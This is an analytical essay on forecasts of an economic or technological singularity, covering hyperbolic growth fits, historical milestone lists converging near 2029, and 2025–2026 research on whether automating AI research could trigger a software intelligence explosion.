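### Hyperbolas and growth modes in economic output

Falling birth rates do not necessarily rule out an economic singularity, since output can grow while population does not. In a 2001 journal article, Johansen and Sornette fitted both population and output and put the singularity date at 2052, give or take ten years. They interpret such a date as a transition to a new regime.

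Their population fits show how loosely the data determine such a date. According to Yakovenko, they tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got values of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 for the exponent k. All three are close to the simple hyperbola's value of 1, given the scatter in the data. Yakovenko rejects the two later dates because his peak formula can't fit the years after 2000 with either of them, but that is a good reason only if one already accepts the peak.

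Long-run output data are less independent of population data than they seem. Many researchers use a series by the economist Brad De Long that goes back a million years. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for William MacAskill's book on the long-term future, explains that De Long started from Kremer's population estimates and, for early periods, inferred income per person from the rate of population growth. The ancient part of the output series is therefore largely derived from population history, so a hyperbola that fits both series should count as passing only one test.

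In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Robin Hanson described the same series differently, modelling output as a sequence of exponential "modes", each with its own constant doubling time. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy and has no visible effect until it outgrows the old one.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
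| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The date for industry looks odd because the model treats the Industrial Revolution as a very gradual transition that was still under way in 2000, when the world economy was actually doubling about every 15 years. A simpler version, which adds four exponentials, had an average error of 1.8 per cent. The best-fitting hyperbola had an error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. But the modes have more adjustable constants than the hyperbola, so they were bound to fit more closely.

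Hanson then asked what another transition would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. His preferred version gave a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. To date the transition, he assumed that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings as one of its predecessors. The simpler version gave 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which of the three most recent predecessors he used. His preferred version gave 1976 or 1996, both already past when he revised the paper. The 2032 date carries little weight because it is based on only two or three earlier transitions. Growth since the revision has not matched the preferred version either, which implied that the doubling time would shorten towards six years. World output took about 19 years to double from 2000.

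### Roodman's random growth model

David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to fit a model of accelerating growth to economic output. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) sought an "outside view", a forecast from the historical record alone, to compare with what economists expect from current conditions. Economists usually expect population growth to slow, poorer countries to finish catching up, and world growth to settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less.

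Roodman's model has the informal form

growth rate of y = sy^B + δ + ε

where y is gross world product, the total output of the world economy. The term sy^B makes growth depend on the size of the economy, δ covers steady influences such as depreciation, and ε is a random shock. An epidemic that delays an invention also delays everything that would have followed from it, so the shocks accumulate, as in Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs. The output is a probability distribution over many possible histories instead of one curve.

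Growth is exponential if the exponent B is zero and accelerates if B is above zero, in which case, without shocks, y reaches infinity at a finite date. Von Foerster's fit corresponds to a B of about 1. Using output since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so when the economy doubles, the sy^B term is multiplied by about 1.46. In the fitted model, the median year for infinite output was 2047, and the probability that output would never become infinite was about 10⁻⁶⁹.

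That last number measures certainty only on the assumption that one equation with constant coefficients has governed the economy for twelve thousand years and will continue to. Roodman does not believe output will become infinite, and he reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. Output might increase enormously, with AI as the most plausible cause, or it might collapse if growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources.

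The median date is early partly because growth is now slower than the historical pattern implies. Ignoring shocks and depreciation, an economy reaches infinity after 1/(B × growth rate) years. At the recent growth rate of about 3 per cent, this is 61 years, or around 2080. Reaching infinity by 2047 would have required the world economy to be growing at about 6.5 per cent in 2019. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by his colleague Tom Davidson, reports that the model gives a 50 per cent chance of annual growth of at least 30 per cent by 2043, whereas standard extrapolations stay at or below 3 per cent.

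In the model's defence, Roodman points out that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. If ideas, capital and population all respond to output, standard growth theory almost never produces a constant positive growth rate unless the economist assumes one. He also answers the objection that ideas are getting harder to find. Growth can accelerate even though each unit of research achieves less, as long as doubling all inputs, including technology, more than doubles output. Acceleration is therefore possible in theory, but whether it describes the past depends on the data.

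### Poor ancient data and a single transition

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel re-examined those data and found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. He reports that Kremer's population figures between 10,000 and 400 BCE seem to derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He also looked at archaeological datasets that, as far as he knew, economists had not analysed before. Most showed no clear hyperbolic pattern, and the best-founded ones were weakly in tension with such a pattern.

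In Kremer's table, the acceleration in population growth before 1500 depends on the estimate for the year 1. The table gives 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rose from 0.037 per cent a year before the year 1 to 0.061 per cent a year between then and 1500. If the true population in the year 1 was 255 million, one and a half times the estimate, then growth slowed from 0.042 to 0.034 per cent a year. Historians can't rule out an error of that size.

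Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he argues that a single transition from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well as a smooth acceleration over ten thousand years. A curve drawn through one jump will look hyperbolic, but the jump gives no reason to expect another. Yakovenko's finding that growth changed pace around 1700 fits this reading, although he also finds slow acceleration before then in the same uncertain figures.

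Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputed the conclusion in a comment on Garfinkel's essay. He accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were mostly unreliable, but thought that discarding them removed one piece of evidence for acceleration without adding any against it. Growth kept speeding up after 1500, when the data are better, and a series of separate exponentials fits that period badly. He also considered continuous acceleration the simpler hypothesis because it has fewer constants to adjust.

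In his reply to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman pointed out that Garfinkel mostly tested whether growth rises in proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1), while a singularity needs only B > 0. The evidence could therefore count against Kremer's version without excluding a slower acceleration. But Roodman also conceded that his own model gave only about a 10 per cent chance of output as high as it was in 1820, which suggests that growth may come in episodes, and he put significant weight on all of those episodes being in the past. He wrote that the data were so poor that it was "not obvious that fancy math gives us more insight than hand-wavy verbal debate".

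Garfinkel's argument about dates is stronger. Christiano's points leave continuous acceleration plausible as a description of the past, and Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, still calls it a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit". But an ambiguous fit can't support a date near 2030, because the date depends on the exact shape of the curve and on whether the curve still applies.

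### Signs of acceleration in the present economy

William Nordhaus, the economist who traced the cost of computing over two centuries, took another approach in work published in 2021, looking for signs of a coming singularity in current statistics. In his model, firms combine information, which is rapidly getting cheaper, with conventional inputs such as labour. If information can easily replace those inputs, firms use more and more of it, it comes to dominate the economy, and growth accelerates. If it can't, the scarce conventional inputs limit output however cheap computing becomes.

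An approaching singularity should therefore show up in economic data well before it arrives. Productivity growth should speed up, and capital, which includes computers and software, should receive a rising share of national income. Nordhaus found that most of his tests were negative and concluded that the singularity was not near. Capital's share had risen, but so slowly that the singularity would still be many decades away. His data end before the recent surge in AI, so they can't show what newer systems will do. The tests remain useful because anyone can repeat them with new data, unlike population estimates for the year 1, which can't be checked with a new count.

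### What broke the loop

The most likely reason the old trend ended is that richer people stopped having more children. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, plots the time the world economy took to double. For most of history, doubling times shrank along a line that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century, but they stopped shrinking around 1960. Alexander explains this using Kremer's loop, in which additional output fed additional people, some of whom became inventors. Additional output now goes into comfort and machines such as tractors, which can replace farm workers but can't invent anything.

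Alexander suggests that AI could restore the loop. If AI systems can do research, money can again buy more researchers, without waiting for children to grow up. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour.

Nordhaus's question about substitution applies here too, because growth will be limited if research still needs experiments, materials or human judgement that can't expand as fast as the number of AI systems. Even if AI does restore the loop, that won't restore the 2030 forecast. The hyperbola reached infinity near 2030 because of the size and growth rate of the human population before 1960. A new loop would start whenever capable enough AI arrived, and its speed would depend on how quickly companies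 could build and run more of it.

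## Lists of historical milestones and the date 2029

Kremer's loop of people and ideas can explain acceleration only since people have existed. Some writers see a much longer pattern, in which major turning points, from the first stars or the origin of life to the computer, come at ever shorter intervals. Kurzweil charts them in *The Singularity Is Near* under the title "Countdown to Singularity". A later analysis of his data gave a date of 2029, though Kurzweil himself did not calculate one from the charts.

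### How Modis, Kurzweil and Panov made their lists

Kurzweil took his data from the physicist Theodore Modis. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis collected 302 dates from thirteen lists of major events, including Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", one from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and one by the biochemist Paul Boyer. He sorted the dates into time buckets that widened logarithmically towards the past, choosing the widths so that each bucket held one cluster. The peaks of the clusters became his 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet.

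Modis estimated how much complexity each of 28 milestones added to the world. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 were equally important. The added complexity is then proportional to 1 divided by that time, so the dates are the only data in his estimates.

Kurzweil left out the Big Bang and plotted the gap after each milestone against how long ago the milestone occurred, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fall close to a straight line. The gaps shrink from 6 billion years, after the formation of the Milky Way, to 45 years, between the discoveries of around 1950 and the internet.

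The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar list in Moscow without knowing of Modis's work, and presented it in 2003. It has 20 turning points, beginning with the origin of life 4 billion years ago and ending with the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Others include the extinction of the dinosaurs, the first stone tools and the rise of cities. Panov plotted 1 divided by the gap between successive turning points, so his curve shows the number of turning points per year.

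### Korotayev's hyperbola

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, applied Panov's method to the list that Kurzweil had used. He looked for the curve, and the singularity date, that fitted best, and found

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where y is the number of milestones per year at date t. R², the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, was 0.999. Panov's list gave almost the same curve, with a singularity in 2027 and an equally high R².

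According to the formula, milestones were about a century apart 200 years before 2029, a millennium apart 2,000 years before, and a million years apart 2 million years before. The table compares the formula with some of Modis's dates.

| Milestone | Years left until 2029 | Actual gap to next milestone (years) | Gap from the formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |
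| Agriculture | 11,029 | 6,093 | 5,370 |
| Writing, first large states | 4,936 | 2,470 | 2,403 |
| Printing press, scientific method | 568 | 314 | 277 |
| Industrial Revolution | 254 | 125 | 124 |
| Modern physics, radio, cars | 129 | 50 | 63 |
| Transistor, nuclear energy, structure of DNA | 79 | 45 | 38 |
| Internet, human genome | 34 | unknown | 17 |

Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for calling this pattern exponential. If it were, the rate of milestones would always take the same time to triple, but on Modis's list it tripled over the first 6 billion years and then nearly tripled between 1775 and 1950. Korotayev is also surprised that Kurzweil does not notice that his charts have the same shape as the graph he uses to illustrate a mathematical singularity a few pages later.

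Kurzweil's word "exponential" is defensible if one counts in milestones instead of years, because each gap is roughly half the one before. But gaps that keep halving add up to a finite time, as in the 40-year example, so the curve has a singularity when plotted against calendar time.

Korotayev reads 2029 as a sign of an inflection, after which change slows down, and not as a date when change becomes infinitely fast. His main argument is that world population followed nearly the same formula until the early 1970s and then departed from it. He thinks change in general began to slow at about that time. The IQ.HSE interview *Andrey Korotayev in Tanzania* reports that he has also placed the turn in 2018, with another to come around 2106. The slowdown may be real, but the milestone lists don't show it, because their last entries, from the 1990s, still lie close to the hyperbola.

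### Why such lists produce a hyperbola

Suppose that x years remain until some date when a milestone occurs, and that the next milestone occurs when x/a years remain. The gap between them is

x − x/a = x(a − 1)/a

and the rate, 1 divided by the gap, is

y = (a/(a − 1)) × (1/x)

This is exactly a hyperbola, whatever the milestones are. The constant is a/(a − 1), which equals 2.054 when a is 1.95. Korotayev's formula therefore means that the time left until 2029 roughly halves from each milestone on the list to the next.

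The constant depends mostly on how finely the compiler divides history. If someone deletes every second milestone from a list with a = 2, a becomes 4 and the constant falls from 2 to 1.33, but the curve is still a hyperbola with the same date. Panov's shorter list has a larger ratio, 2.67 by his calculation.

The ratio doesn't even have to be constant. On Modis's list it varies between 1.5 and 4, and the formula gets some gaps wrong by a factor of about 1.5. R² is still 0.999 because the regression uses logarithms and the rates span more than eight orders of magnitude, so errors of this size barely lower it. Modis had already objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), his review of Kurzweil's book, that a high R² is weak evidence that a curve fits.

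The fit is also very weak evidence for the date. Repeating the regression on Modis's list with the singularity fixed at either 2010 or 2045 gives an R² of 0.999, and fixing it at 2100 lowers R² only to 0.998. Moving the singularity by a few decades makes almost no difference to the fit for events millions of years ago, so only the last few milestones help to determine the date. If the last two are g years apart, the time left after the last one is g/(a − 1). With a = 2, this equals the last gap, so a gap of 45 years ending in 1995 points to 2040. Other methods give other dates. Panov calculated 2004 from the same list from which Korotayev got 2027, and the exponential that Modis fitted to his own milestones gives about 2020.

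The last few milestones on Modis's list are also largely his own choice. Of the twelve lists by other people, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and its calendar format distorted the spacing of recent events. Modis added his own list as a thirteenth, partly to fill that gap. He later admitted that the other twelve had heavily influenced it. He also complained that Kurzweil claimed 15 independent sources even though one was the average of 13 of the others.

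Modis's buckets may also have contributed to the pattern. If buckets widen by a constant factor towards the past and each supplies one milestone, the gaps between milestones will widen by roughly the same factor. Modis defends his choice by saying the clusters were already visible when he plotted the dates on ordinary scales, but someone compiling the list who expected a steady pace of change would have had no reason to choose such buckets.

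### Could memory explain the pattern?

People remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past, and this alone could make the gaps between listed milestones seem to halve. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this problem after making his own list in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. Counting a lifetime as 80 years, he placed major developments at 512 lifetimes before 2040, then 256, 128 and so on down to half a lifetime. The list runs from modern humans leaving Africa to personal computers and the World Wide Web. He allowed each date an error of around 10 per cent, and he included printing twice, for its invention in China and its arrival in Europe.

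Schmidhuber then asked whether history was converging "again". He suggested that a historian in 1525 could have noted that Western printing began around 1444, that Europeans reached America 48 years later and that the Reformation followed after another 24. If the intervals had kept halving, history would have converged in 1540.

Schmidhuber proposed that individuals and societies give equal amounts of memory to time intervals that double in length going back into the past. For example, the period between two and four lifetimes ago gets about as much space as the period between four and eight. A historian who picks one milestone from each interval will get a ratio of 2, and therefore a hyperbola, even if the pace of change has been constant. Schmidhuber also warned readers about his own motives, since he was born in 1963 and wanted to live to see the convergence, which he had dated to 2040.

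Modis described the same worry in 2012. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) argues that the very greatest milestones survive in memory, and that his curves depend mainly on the six since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten any. This is a fair reply to the worry about forgotten milestones. However, the date also depends on judgements such as ranking the internet with the printing press, and his argument does less to show that later generations will agree with them.

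Old histories could settle whether memory produces the pattern. If it does, the singularity should always fall shortly after the list was compiled, whereas a real law of history should give roughly the same date in every century. Korotayev mentions one early case, a 1909 calculation by the American historian Henry Adams. One version gave 1921, which fits the memory explanation, but the other gave 2025, so the case is inconclusive.

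### Modis's forecast of a slowdown

Modis has rejected the singularity interpretation since his first paper on the milestones. He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the complexity added by each successive milestone, and the S-curve fitted somewhat better. He later wrote that the data were too uncertain to give this difference much weight. He also argues more broadly that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever, so the milestones must eventually become rarer.

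The exponential curve implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, while the S-curve implied none until about 2033. In an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* some twenty years later, Modis reported that none of the three had appeared. He has since accepted AI as a milestone, dated to 2023. That is 28 years after the internet, twice the gap the exponential implied but ten years earlier than the S-curve implied. His new S-curve, fitted to a revised list for which ChatGPT supplied 25 of the 128 entries, puts the next milestone between 2050 and 2052.

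Korotayev's formula, taken literally, requires milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Modis counts only one in that period, but he has no measurement that would exclude others a supporter of the formula might nominate, such as the smartphone or the 2012 breakthrough in deep learning. The formula's apparent failure therefore depends on which events he counts, and his evidence for a slowdown has the same weakness as Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration.

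His S-curves have also failed when checked against data. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) claimed that internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States at 72 per cent of the population and would not rise much above 67 per cent in the European Union. Both shares have since passed 90 per cent.

### What the agreement between the lists shows

Korotayev had "serious doubts" about the lists when he first saw them, and he still has many complaints about the choice and dating of the milestones. He changed his mind because Modis and Panov, working independently and with no source in common, had arrived at nearly the same curve. Modis relied on Western works, while most of Panov's sources were Russian. Only one milestone has the same name and date on both lists, and the lists barely correspond for most of the time between the Cambrian explosion and modern humans.

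In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (2017), Akop Nazaretyan, a Russian scholar of long-term history, treats the agreement between independent calculations as a forecast of a global turning point near the middle of this century. Korotayev objects that nobody had extrapolated the hyperbola to that period, and that Panov's own result was 2004.

Modis and Panov made their lists independently, so neither copied the other, and one person's whim is an unlikely explanation for the curve. But they could still have shared a way of thinking. Both were physicists who drew up their lists around 2000 and would have known the last few centuries far better than the Stone Age. If each spaced his milestones by a roughly constant ratio, both lists would necessarily give a hyperbola. The lists give nearly identical singularity dates because both have a milestone in 1950 and end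 with one in the 1990s. Korotayev regards the match as largely a coincidence.

The lists name very different events, which favours the memory explanation. If a particular sequence of revolutions had produced the curve, two careful compilers should mostly have found the same revolutions. When they choose different ones and still get the same curve, it more likely comes from how they space their choices.

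Korotayev has one argument that does not depend on anyone's memory. He cites Alexey Fomin's calculation that, during human history, the population multiplied by about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's turning points and the next, close to the factor of 2.67 by which the gaps shrink. Korotayev thinks this suggests that more people bring about the next revolution sooner, as in Kremer's model. But if population is inversely proportional to the time left before 2027, then dividing the time left by 2.67 multiplies the population by 2.67. The match would therefore appear for any events whose gaps shrink by that factor, including invented ones. Population growth also can't explain why the same formula fits the billions of years before there were any people.

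## Whether AI that improves AI could cause a runaway acceleration

Good argued that if machines could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His argument gives no date, but unlike forecasts based on population curves or lists of milestones, it describes how the acceleration would happen. Economists have since turned this mechanism into a growth model, and in 2026 AI companies published measurements relevant to it.

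### Good's argument, premise by premise

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument its usual form. He writes AI for human-level AI, AI+ for AI that is more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
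3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise, and therefore the conclusion that there will be AI++, holds only "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a war or a ban prevents it. "Before long" may mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades, so someone can accept the whole argument and expect nothing unusual in 2030.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that engineers will eventually be able to emulate. His argument requires only a machine that performs as well as people do, so it doesn't depend on whether a computer could really think or be conscious, which some philosophers doubt. Massimo Pigliucci, in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), complained instead that the speaker in a talk on the subject refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Without a scale, "far greater than human"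 is hard to interpret. Economists avoid much of this problem by asking about one ability, AI research, whose results they can at least partly measure.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. If they use a method that they can extend, extending it will produce AI+. Some methods can't be extended. Parents, for example, produce human-level intelligence but can't produce superhuman children by trying harder. The main objection is that AI training might be similar, because a system that learns from human writing and demonstrations may run out of material at about the human level. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly escaped this limit by having models learn from those of their own attempts that pass a check. The objection is stronger in biology, where a check may require a slow and costly experiment.

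The third premise is that this step repeats, which requires each gain in intelligence to bring a sufficient gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The usual objection is diminishing returns. Suppose a machine builds a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent, which builds one that is 5 per cent more intelligent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains continue indefinitely, but their total never exceeds about 21 per cent.

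The last objection is from Jesse Prinz (2013), who thought the most serious problem was that human life might end long before anyone built such a machine. Chalmers also counts people's unwillingness to build it and their active efforts to prevent it as possible defeaters, so his version leaves open whether people could stop an intelligence explosion.

In a later reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers described the explosion as a "rapid" increase in intelligence. How rapid it would be depends on how quickly returns diminish, which the premises don't determine.

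### The growth model

Recent research is mostly about what would happen if AI systems took over AI research while the stock of computer chips stayed fixed. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, focus on this case because software, which here means everything except the hardware, including training methods and data, can improve without new chip factories.

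The key quantity is r, the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1, every doubling of software takes twice as much research as the one before. In general it takes 2^(1/r) times as much. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that their effective number grows in proportion to the quality of their software. After each doubling there are twice as many researchers, so the time for the next doubling changes by a factor of

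2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Research needed, relative to last doubling | Researchers, relative to last doubling | Time, relative to last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 2 | 1.19 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 1.9 | 1.44 | 2 | 0.72 |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take only about nine times as long as the first, which is a mathematical singularity like the one in Kremer's loop of people and ideas. But software must eventually approach physical limits, and r must then fall below 1.

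An r below 1 doesn't rule out a large burst of progress. Suppose that automation makes research ten times as fast overnight and that r is 0.8. Progress would then slow, returning to its old pace in less than two years, but by that time software quality would have risen 10,000-fold. At the old pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, it would have risen less than 30-fold over the same period. For this reason, Davidson and Houlden treat the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software as separate parameters from r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

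The initial speed-up could be large because companies can run many copies of an AI system. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens to do work that takes a person a day. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than present systems.

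All these calculations assume that AI can do every part of the research and that nothing else, such as data or computing power, runs short. They also assume that doubling software quality doubles the effective number of researchers. This is exactly right if the improvement halves the cost of running each system, because the company can then run twice as many. But nobody knows how many more researchers a more intelligent system is worth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) therefore calls the process in such models a "labour explosion", and notes that they do not model the growth of intelligence itself.

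### Published estimates of r

Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. In image recognition, for example, OpenAI found that the computing power needed to run a system at a given level of accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, halving about every 15 months. They concluded that software in several fields had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts r above 1.

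Chan and colleagues use newer estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for Epoch AI later in 2025. Their central values for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field. This method misses work in neighbouring fields and can make the estimates too high or too low.

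A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. Some improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only when developers train with a lot of computing power. An analyst who credits these gains entirely to research will overestimate what researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

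Chan and colleagues averaged the three central estimates and calculated that, after full automation, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Their model is

dA/dt = A^(1 − β)E^λ

where A is software quality, E is research effort, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much additional researchers contribute, and r = λ/β. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas the economic model from which the formula comes normally takes λ to be at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Keeping the same r of about 1.4 but setting λ to 1 stretches the year and a half to nearly two years. The result is therefore less sensitive to λ than to the assumption that r stays above 1 through a dozen doublings.

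### Whether experiments need more computing power

Researchers mostly test new training methods by running experiments, which require chips. Epoch AI estimated that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, leaving 10 per cent for the final training of its models. If millions of AI systems doing research had to share the same chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

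Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works if useful experiments can stay small. But suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1 per cent as much computing power as the largest training run. A hundred experiments would then need at least as much computing power as that run, however efficient the algorithms become, because efficiency gains apply equally to both.

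In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how AI companies responded to changes in the price of chips relative to researchers' salaries. A company that can easily substitute between chips and researchers should use more of whichever gets cheaper. The results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues interpret the data as ruling out a software-only explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and leaving the question open otherwise.

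Developers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, which suggests that experiments don't always have to grow. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for initial training had become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale and only 1.5 times at small scale. A method that helps only at large scale is hard to discover in a small experiment. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider another explanation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Companies expected to have ever more chips, so their researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models. With a fixed number of chips, they might have found different methods.

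More historical data of the same kind probably won't settle the question, because computing power and research staff grew together. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

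### How quickly the loop can repeat

Experiments and training also take time, and a large training run can last three months or more. The formulas above ignore this by treating improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped to produce the next. But Ord shows that if every trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many trips fit before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so there can be no mathematical singularity, however large the steps become. A singularity requires the time per trip to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period.

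A system that starts at level 1 and gains the square of its current level every three months rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 within a year. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A² with time in units of three months, reaches infinity at the end of the first three months. The three-month delay between gains removes the singularity, but growth is still far faster than exponential.

The delay also weakens forecasts that assume ever-shorter doubling times. Once companies could no longer shorten each cycle of improvement, each one would have to bring a larger gain to keep doubling times shrinking. However, companies can improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch, and more efficient training would shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much such measures could reduce the delay.

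### AI-led research at Anthropic and OpenAI

By 2026, AI systems did much of the work at the companies that build them. Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, and that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

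AI also seems to contribute to research decisions, not only to programming. When Anthropic compared its models' choices with those of human researchers, models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, presumably because it saw a benefit.

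These figures come from companies that have an interest in seeming advanced, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work AI had led. The figures also measure how much AI does, which is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If the 26 per cent of work led by AI had taken no time and staff had done the rest at their usual speed, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. For research to go ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90 per cent of the work in no time, including the parts that are hardest to automate. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

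The measured results of AI use are less dramatic than the amount of use. METR's central estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was less than twofold, and Naam's figures for research at OpenAI fell short of the forecasts from METR's chart. Neither result rules out a feedback loop, because a weak one would produce only a modest speed-up. But a speed-up could also have other causes, such as more chips.

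### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The economist Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors tried to measure the strength of the loop, in which better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort improves the software. They asked whether AI progress would accelerate if human labour and computing power stayed constant. By their condition, the acceleration sustains itself if a 1 per cent improvement in software leads, after one trip around the loop, to a further improvement of more than 1 per cent.

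Cunningham and colleagues start from estimates that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also tripled, so doubling efficiency has required doubling effort. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point improvement in AI must therefore double research effort, which is roughly 15 per cent more effort per point.

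For comparison, they used an estimate by Anthropic's staff, who said in 2026 that AI had made them four times as productive. The company's best public models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when studies found little or no benefit from AI in programming. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. Passing the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. The true figure is probably lower than 9 per cent, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because labour is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

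The threshold is uncertain. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient each year, the highest estimate listed, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent per point, and a 9 per cent gain would exceed it. If research effort has more than tripled each year because companies now run so many AI systems, the threshold rises. The calculation is best treated as a method that companies could apply to their own unpublished figures.

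Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI cuts the cost of one by 99%. The total cost falls by only about half, and further cuts to that process barely reduce it. AI is likely to help most with algorithms whose results a program can check quickly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, and think an acceleration in programming and mathematics is more likely in the near term than one across all abilities.

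Chan and colleagues weighed much of the same evidence and drew a more urgent conclusion in a paper GovAI published on 28 September 2026. The co-authors come from several camps and include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They accept that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They describe a software-driven explosion as a coherent possibility that fits the existing evidence, which they call preliminary and mixed.

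The two papers differ mainly in emphasis. Neither finds that a runaway loop has begun, and both allow that one could begin within a few years. Chan and colleagues base their warning largely on the stakes, since waiting for clear evidence would be dangerous if an explosion could start before anyone outside the companies noticed. That danger is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't make an explosion more likely.

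### Adoption outside the laboratories

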